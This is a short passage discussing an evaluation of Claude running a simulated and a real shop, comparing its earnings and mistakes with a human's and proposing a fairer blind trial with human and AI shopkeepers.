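Claude earned much more on average than the person did, partly because it noticed that sales rose on certain days, which the person missed. But its worst run ended below the $500 it had started with. The person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they tried. That is plausible, but one run and a personal estimate can't establish it. The person got through 67 simulated days, while Claude kept making sales for 102 on average.

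For some purposes, it is fair to compare Claudius with a novice. Neither has run a shop before, and anyone new to the job might underprice a tungsten cube or give colleagues too many discounts. But a novice could walk over to the fridge, remember last week's argument about discounts without notes, and recognise when a colleague was joking. Claude, though, has learned from far more writing about business than any novice has read. Someone deciding whether to use Claude would want to compare it with whoever would otherwise run the shop, and to take that person's wages into account.

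A fairer trial would give several people and several copies of Claude the same budget, tools and time, and have them all work only through text. Customers would also have to treat them alike, which may be the hardest condition to meet. Few people would spend 140 messages trying to convince a human colleague that he was a Soviet vending machine, so the trial would have to hide from customers which shopkeepers were human.
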